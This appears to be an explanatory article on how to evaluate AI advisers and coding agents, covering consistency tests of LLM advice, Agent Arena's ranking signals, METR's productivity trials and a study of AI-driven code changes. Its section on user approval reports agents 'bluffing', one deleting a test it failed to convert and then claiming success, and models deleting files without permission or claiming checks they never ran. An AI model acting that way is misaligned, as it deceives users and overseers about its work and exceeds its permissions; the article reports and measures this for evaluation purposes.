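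Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended a yes vote in all 600 of its first-round answers, even when a family earning $75,000 would pay $15,000 in tax over five years. GPT-4o mini still recommended yes 87% of the time at the highest tax. If a model never switches to no, there is no value to compare across areas or incomes, so the scope and income tests provide almost no information about it.

Price affected Claude Sonnet 4.5's and GPT-4o's answers about a distant watershed, but barely affected their answers about the family's own. In five of eight comparisons, their answers also gave the full region a lower value than the local watershed within it, although the region was about 25 times larger.

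The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every test of this kind that Alexander and Kling could score. At $3,000, Sonnet 5 never recommended yes and Terra did so 8% of the time. Some of these tests were easy to pass, because the survey couldn't distinguish between values above $3,000.

### Why coherent answers can be wrong

Sonnet 5 and Terra passed the same tests but would give the same family different advice. Sonnet 5's estimated value for a one-level improvement in the local watershed was $1,155 a year, and Terra's was $1,623. If the tax were $1,400, Sonnet 5 would usually recommend voting no and Terra voting yes. At least one of them would be giving bad advice, and the tests can't show which.

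People valued the same improvement at $316. Across the nine policies, Sonnet 5's values averaged about four times the human means and Terra's about six times. The human figures aren't necessarily correct either, because the respondents were also voting on a hypothetical tax and their watersheds varied in size. But a gap this large is a good reason to doubt the models' values.

The tests missed the gap because they check only the direction in which answers change. If a model multiplied all its values by four, its yes votes would still fall as the tax rose, and it would still value a Level 2 minimum above a Level 3 one. Alexander and Kling point out that a model could also pass by recommending a fixed share of income, with a discount for distance, without weighing the policy itself. Or it may have learned from economics papers in its training data which answers pass the tests.

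Asking for the same judgment in another format can expose contradictions. When Alexander and Kling asked Haiku for the most that a family earning $100,000 should pay, its median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650. That contradicts its yes votes at $3,000 for a poorer family. Haiku's votes could come from a habit of agreeing, or from a habit of choosing the last option, since the researchers always listed "No" before "Yes" in the voting question.

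The publisher can run similar tests cheaply. Suppose it asks each model whether to cut the opening of each of 40 chapters. When it repeats the question in a fresh conversation, each model changes its answer on three chapters, so a few changes are due to chance. It then asks again, adding that the author has won a major prize. Model A changes its answer on four chapters and Model B on 15, almost always from "cut" to "keep". The prize has no bearing on whether an opening drags, though it might affect how an adviser phrases a criticism.

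A model that recommended cutting every opening would pass the prize test, so the publisher also needs to test changes that *should* affect the verdict, such as adding two pages of dull backstory to openings that the models wanted to keep. Even a model that passes both kinds of test might object to every prologue, including one that a novel needs.

### Behaviour in use: Agent Arena

In June 2026, Arena launched Agent Arena, which scores models on how people respond to them while working with them. A user gives a single agent a job, such as building a website or analysing a file, and can keep working with it for hundreds of turns. In one week, users submitted 160,480 tasks. Writing code made up 17.5% of them, research and lookup 10.8%, and creating documents 9.1%.

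Arena picks the model for each session at random and doesn't reveal its name. If users could choose, those with the hardest jobs might pick the most expensive model and make it look worse than it is. Random assignment spreads the hard jobs evenly across the models. Assignment isn't fully random, though, because Arena sometimes switches models mid-session when a response is likely to fail.

The ranking originally combined five signals. According to the update of 18 November 2026, Arena now gives equal weight to four:

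- **Task completion**, earlier called confirmed success, records whether the user's last click on a task was to approve or disapprove.
- **Praise versus complaint** compares how often the user's messages explicitly praise the work and how often they complain about it.
- **Steerability** is the share of corrections after which the model's next response gets the work back on track.
- **Bash reliability** reflects how few retries a model needs after its own mistake makes a computer command fail.

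The signal that Arena dropped from the ranking penalized models for trying to use tools that didn't exist.

For each signal, Arena estimates the effect of using one model instead of an average one. Suppose three models complete 72%, 66% and 57% of their tasks. The average is 65%, so the first model's effect is +7 percentage points. If a fourth model that completes 85% were added, the average would rise to 70% and the first model's effect would shrink to +2, although that model hadn't changed. Arena weights the sessions so that a model doesn't dominate the average just because it ran more of them, and gives recent sessions more weight.

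Random assignment makes all the sessions comparable, but some signals use only part of them. Steerability counts only cases where a user corrected the model, and better models need fewer corrections. Suppose Model A makes ten mistakes in 100 tasks, all hard to fix, and fixes five. Model B makes 40, mostly easy to fix, and fixes 30. B has higher steerability (75% against 50%) but leaves its users with more unfixed mistakes (ten against five). Bash reliability has the same weakness because it counts only what happens after a command fails.

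The overall score can also hide differences that matter to a buyer. On 22 November 2026, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) covered 69 models and more than a million sessions. Claude Fable 5.2 led overall by 107 points, but it was eight points behind Claude Sonnet 5.5 on task completion, so its lead came from the other signals. The median task cost $33.11 with Fable 5.2 and $8.38 with Sonnet 5.5. A company that cares mostly about getting jobs approved could reasonably choose Sonnet.

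### What user approval hides

Users can judge only the work they see. An agent may change dozens of files and then write a short summary, and many users will read only the summary. When Arena launched the ranking, it reported that agents sometimes present incomplete work as complete, which it calls "bluffing". If the user doesn't notice, the agent could receive both a click of approval and a message of praise.

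In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions for Transluce and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. One agent that had to convert a set of tests to a new format deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported "Integration Tests Converted" with a green tick.

A forum version of *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* judges misrepresentation by whether a user who read only the agent's prose would be misled when the agent's own logs or reasoning contained the accurate information. The evaluator doesn't have to prove that the agent lied on purpose. By that standard, calling code "working" without having run it counts as misrepresentation even if the code works.

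On 8 October 2026, Arena introduced the Arena Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions on three kinds of failure: acting beyond the user's request or permissions, attributing something to the user that the evidence contradicts, and claiming to have finished a task that isn't finished. Arena found that newer generations did better, but that even the best models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have done checks they hadn't done.

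Failures like these can reverse a ranking that relies on approval. Suppose Models A and B each attempt 1,000 tasks, and users approve 800 of A's and 820 of B's. Someone then reads the logs and finds that 10 of A's approved tasks and 50 of B's were unfinished. Removing those leaves A with 790 completed tasks and B with 770.

Logs also can't show problems that appear later, such as a program breaking after a month or a report leading its reader to a bad decision. Approval doesn't show whether users would have done better without the agent, because every session on the site includes one. Measuring that requires a comparison with people who work without AI.

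### Outcomes: METR's trial of developers

METR made this comparison in early 2025 with 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or disallowed AI on each task. The developers completed 246 tasks. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

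Many productivity studies count lines of code or code changes, which AI can increase without getting any more done, for instance by writing longer code or splitting one job into three. This trial avoided that problem by fixing the tasks in advance, so only the time they took could change.

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the results were equivalent to:

| | Minutes with AI allowed |
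|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The developers thought AI had made them faster, but it had made them slower. Experts had predicted bigger time savings than the developers did: 39% among economics experts and 38% among machine learning experts.

The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would take longer, as their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, but they misjudged how much AI would help. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

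The slowdown is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%. The developers knew when they were using AI and reported their own times, although Becker and colleagues checked many of these against recordings. The projects were also unusually hard for AI to help with, since they averaged over a million lines of code and the developers already knew them well. The developers' misjudgment is better established, because the 20% saving they reported is far outside the interval. METR (2025) wrote the following month that the evidence that people estimate their speedup badly was much more robust than the evidence that AI slows developers down.

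This is also a reason to be cautious about using praise and approval to measure usefulness. Many of these developers would presumably have clicked "approve" after using the tools on their own projects, often for dozens of hours.

### Why repeating the trial became difficult

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The results, which METR (2026) published in February, suggested that AI sped developers up, whereas the first trial had found a slowdown. Tasks took the returning developers an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new developers 4% less. Both intervals included no effect, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

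METR considers these figures unreliable because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

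Leaving out such tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. AI would save one hour on each of eight tasks and eight hours on each of the other two, or 24% of the total time. If the developer leaves those two out of the trial, the measured saving is 10%.

Developers who used several agents at once also struggled to say how long each task took, because they worked on something else while they waited. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much. Today's agents are newer still, so neither trial is a good guide to their effect.

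### More code and more to review

Companies keep records of their programmers' work even when no one runs a trial. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief had set a goal of using AI to double, within twelve months, the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) that each engineer got merged into its software.

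The company reached the target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that rise may have had other causes, such as pressure from the target, so He and colleagues compared each developer before and after starting to use AI, and adjusted for the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. For example, if AI users go from 20 requests to 36 (1.8 times as many) while their colleagues go from 20 to 24 (1.2 times as many), the estimated effect of AI is a 1.8 / 1.2 = 1.5-fold increase.

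Their main estimate was close to that, at 1.46 times for the level of AI use in April 2026. Nobody assigned AI at random, though, so heavy users may have been people whose output was about to rise anyway. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adopting AI at about 14% and 18%, and chance could explain either result. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. This is plausible but hard to check, because few developers were still working without AI by the end.

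The effect also depended on the age of the code. Output rose by about 44% in projects started since 2022 and by about 12% in older ones, though chance could explain the smaller rise. The newer projects also used more modern technology, so age may not be the whole explanation. METR's evidence is mixed. Becker and colleagues found signs that the size and maturity of their projects contributed to the slowdown, but in the second trial the estimated time saving was smaller for new developers than for returning ones, even though some of the new developers worked on smaller and younger projects.

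The developers don't seem to have reached the target just by splitting up their work. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the extra pull requests included proportionally more new features and bug fixes. But the number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%.

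The proportion of changes that developers later undid stayed flat, which suggests that the code didn't get obviously worse. This is weaker evidence than it would have been before, because fewer people were looking closely at the code. That drop in scrutiny matters because METR found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed automatic tests. He and colleagues say that none of their checks measures what the extra code accomplished.

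To find that out, an evaluator would have to measure how much of the code reached customers and whether they used it. If reviewing, testing and deciding what to build slow down a company more than writing code does, doubling the number of code changes could produce a much smaller gain in finished software.

### Cost, delay and strength of evidence

| Check | Cost | Delay | What it can show | What it can miss |
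|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency tests | Low, since they need no human raters | Days | Advice that contradicts itself or ignores something relevant | Advice that is consistently bad |
| Behaviour in use | High to set up, low per session | Weeks | Whether users accept the work and how often they correct it | Faults that users don't notice, and later harm |
| Randomized trial | High | Months | Whether a tool improves an outcome for the people and tasks in the trial | Effects on other people and tasks, or of newer models |
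| Existing records | Low if an organization shares them | Months or years | How output changes over a long period | Whether AI caused the change, and often what the output was worth |

Alexander and Kling collected their votes in four days. METR's first trial involved about 490 hours of work, or roughly $74,000 in developers' pay alone at $150 an hour. Agent Arena needed a website that many people wanted to use, which most evaluators don't have.

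Surveys cost less than trials. METR (2026) called them "a flawed but useful complement" to other evidence, because people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities. Surveys are better for learning what people use a tool for than for measuring how much time it saves them.

### A trial for the editing adviser

The publisher's best choice is a small randomized trial in which writers revise chapters with each model's help. Consistency tests can only rule out a bad adviser. Relying on writers' approval would repeat the problem with the first trial's votes, since the writers may have liked Model B for its kindness. Sales and reviews would take years to come in.

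Each writer chooses two chapters that they already plan to revise. The publisher then tosses a coin to decide which chapter gets comments from Model A and which from Model B. Choosing the chapters first prevents writers from saving their most troublesome ones for the model they prefer. An editor who hasn't seen the comments reads the original and revised versions of both chapters and decides which chapter improved more.

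The editor's verdict is still a preference judgment and could reflect personal taste. But the editor judges the chapters instead of the comments, so flattery, bold text and a confident tone can help a model only if they lead the writer to revise better.

A writer might learn something from one model's comments and use it in the other chapter. Giving each writer only one model would prevent this. But as METR notes about its own trials, assigning people instead of tasks makes an effect harder to detect, and the publisher has a limited number of writers. The publisher could instead vary which chapter comes first, so that neither model benefits more than the other.

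With 60 writers, one model would have to win at least 39 of the 60 comparisons before the publisher could easily rule out chance. If the better model would win 70% of such comparisons in the long run, the trial has about a four in five chance of detecting that. If it would win only 60%, the chance is about one in four, and raising it to four in five would take nearly 200 pairs of chapters. At two hours of an editor's time per pair, the larger trial would take nearly 400 hours instead of 120.

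The smaller trial is probably enough. If neither model clearly wins, the difference between them is unlikely to be large, and the publisher can reasonably choose the cheaper one. Writers could also revise a third chapter without AI, which would show whether either model is worth paying for. The publisher should record how long each revision takes, since the writers may misjudge how much time they saved.
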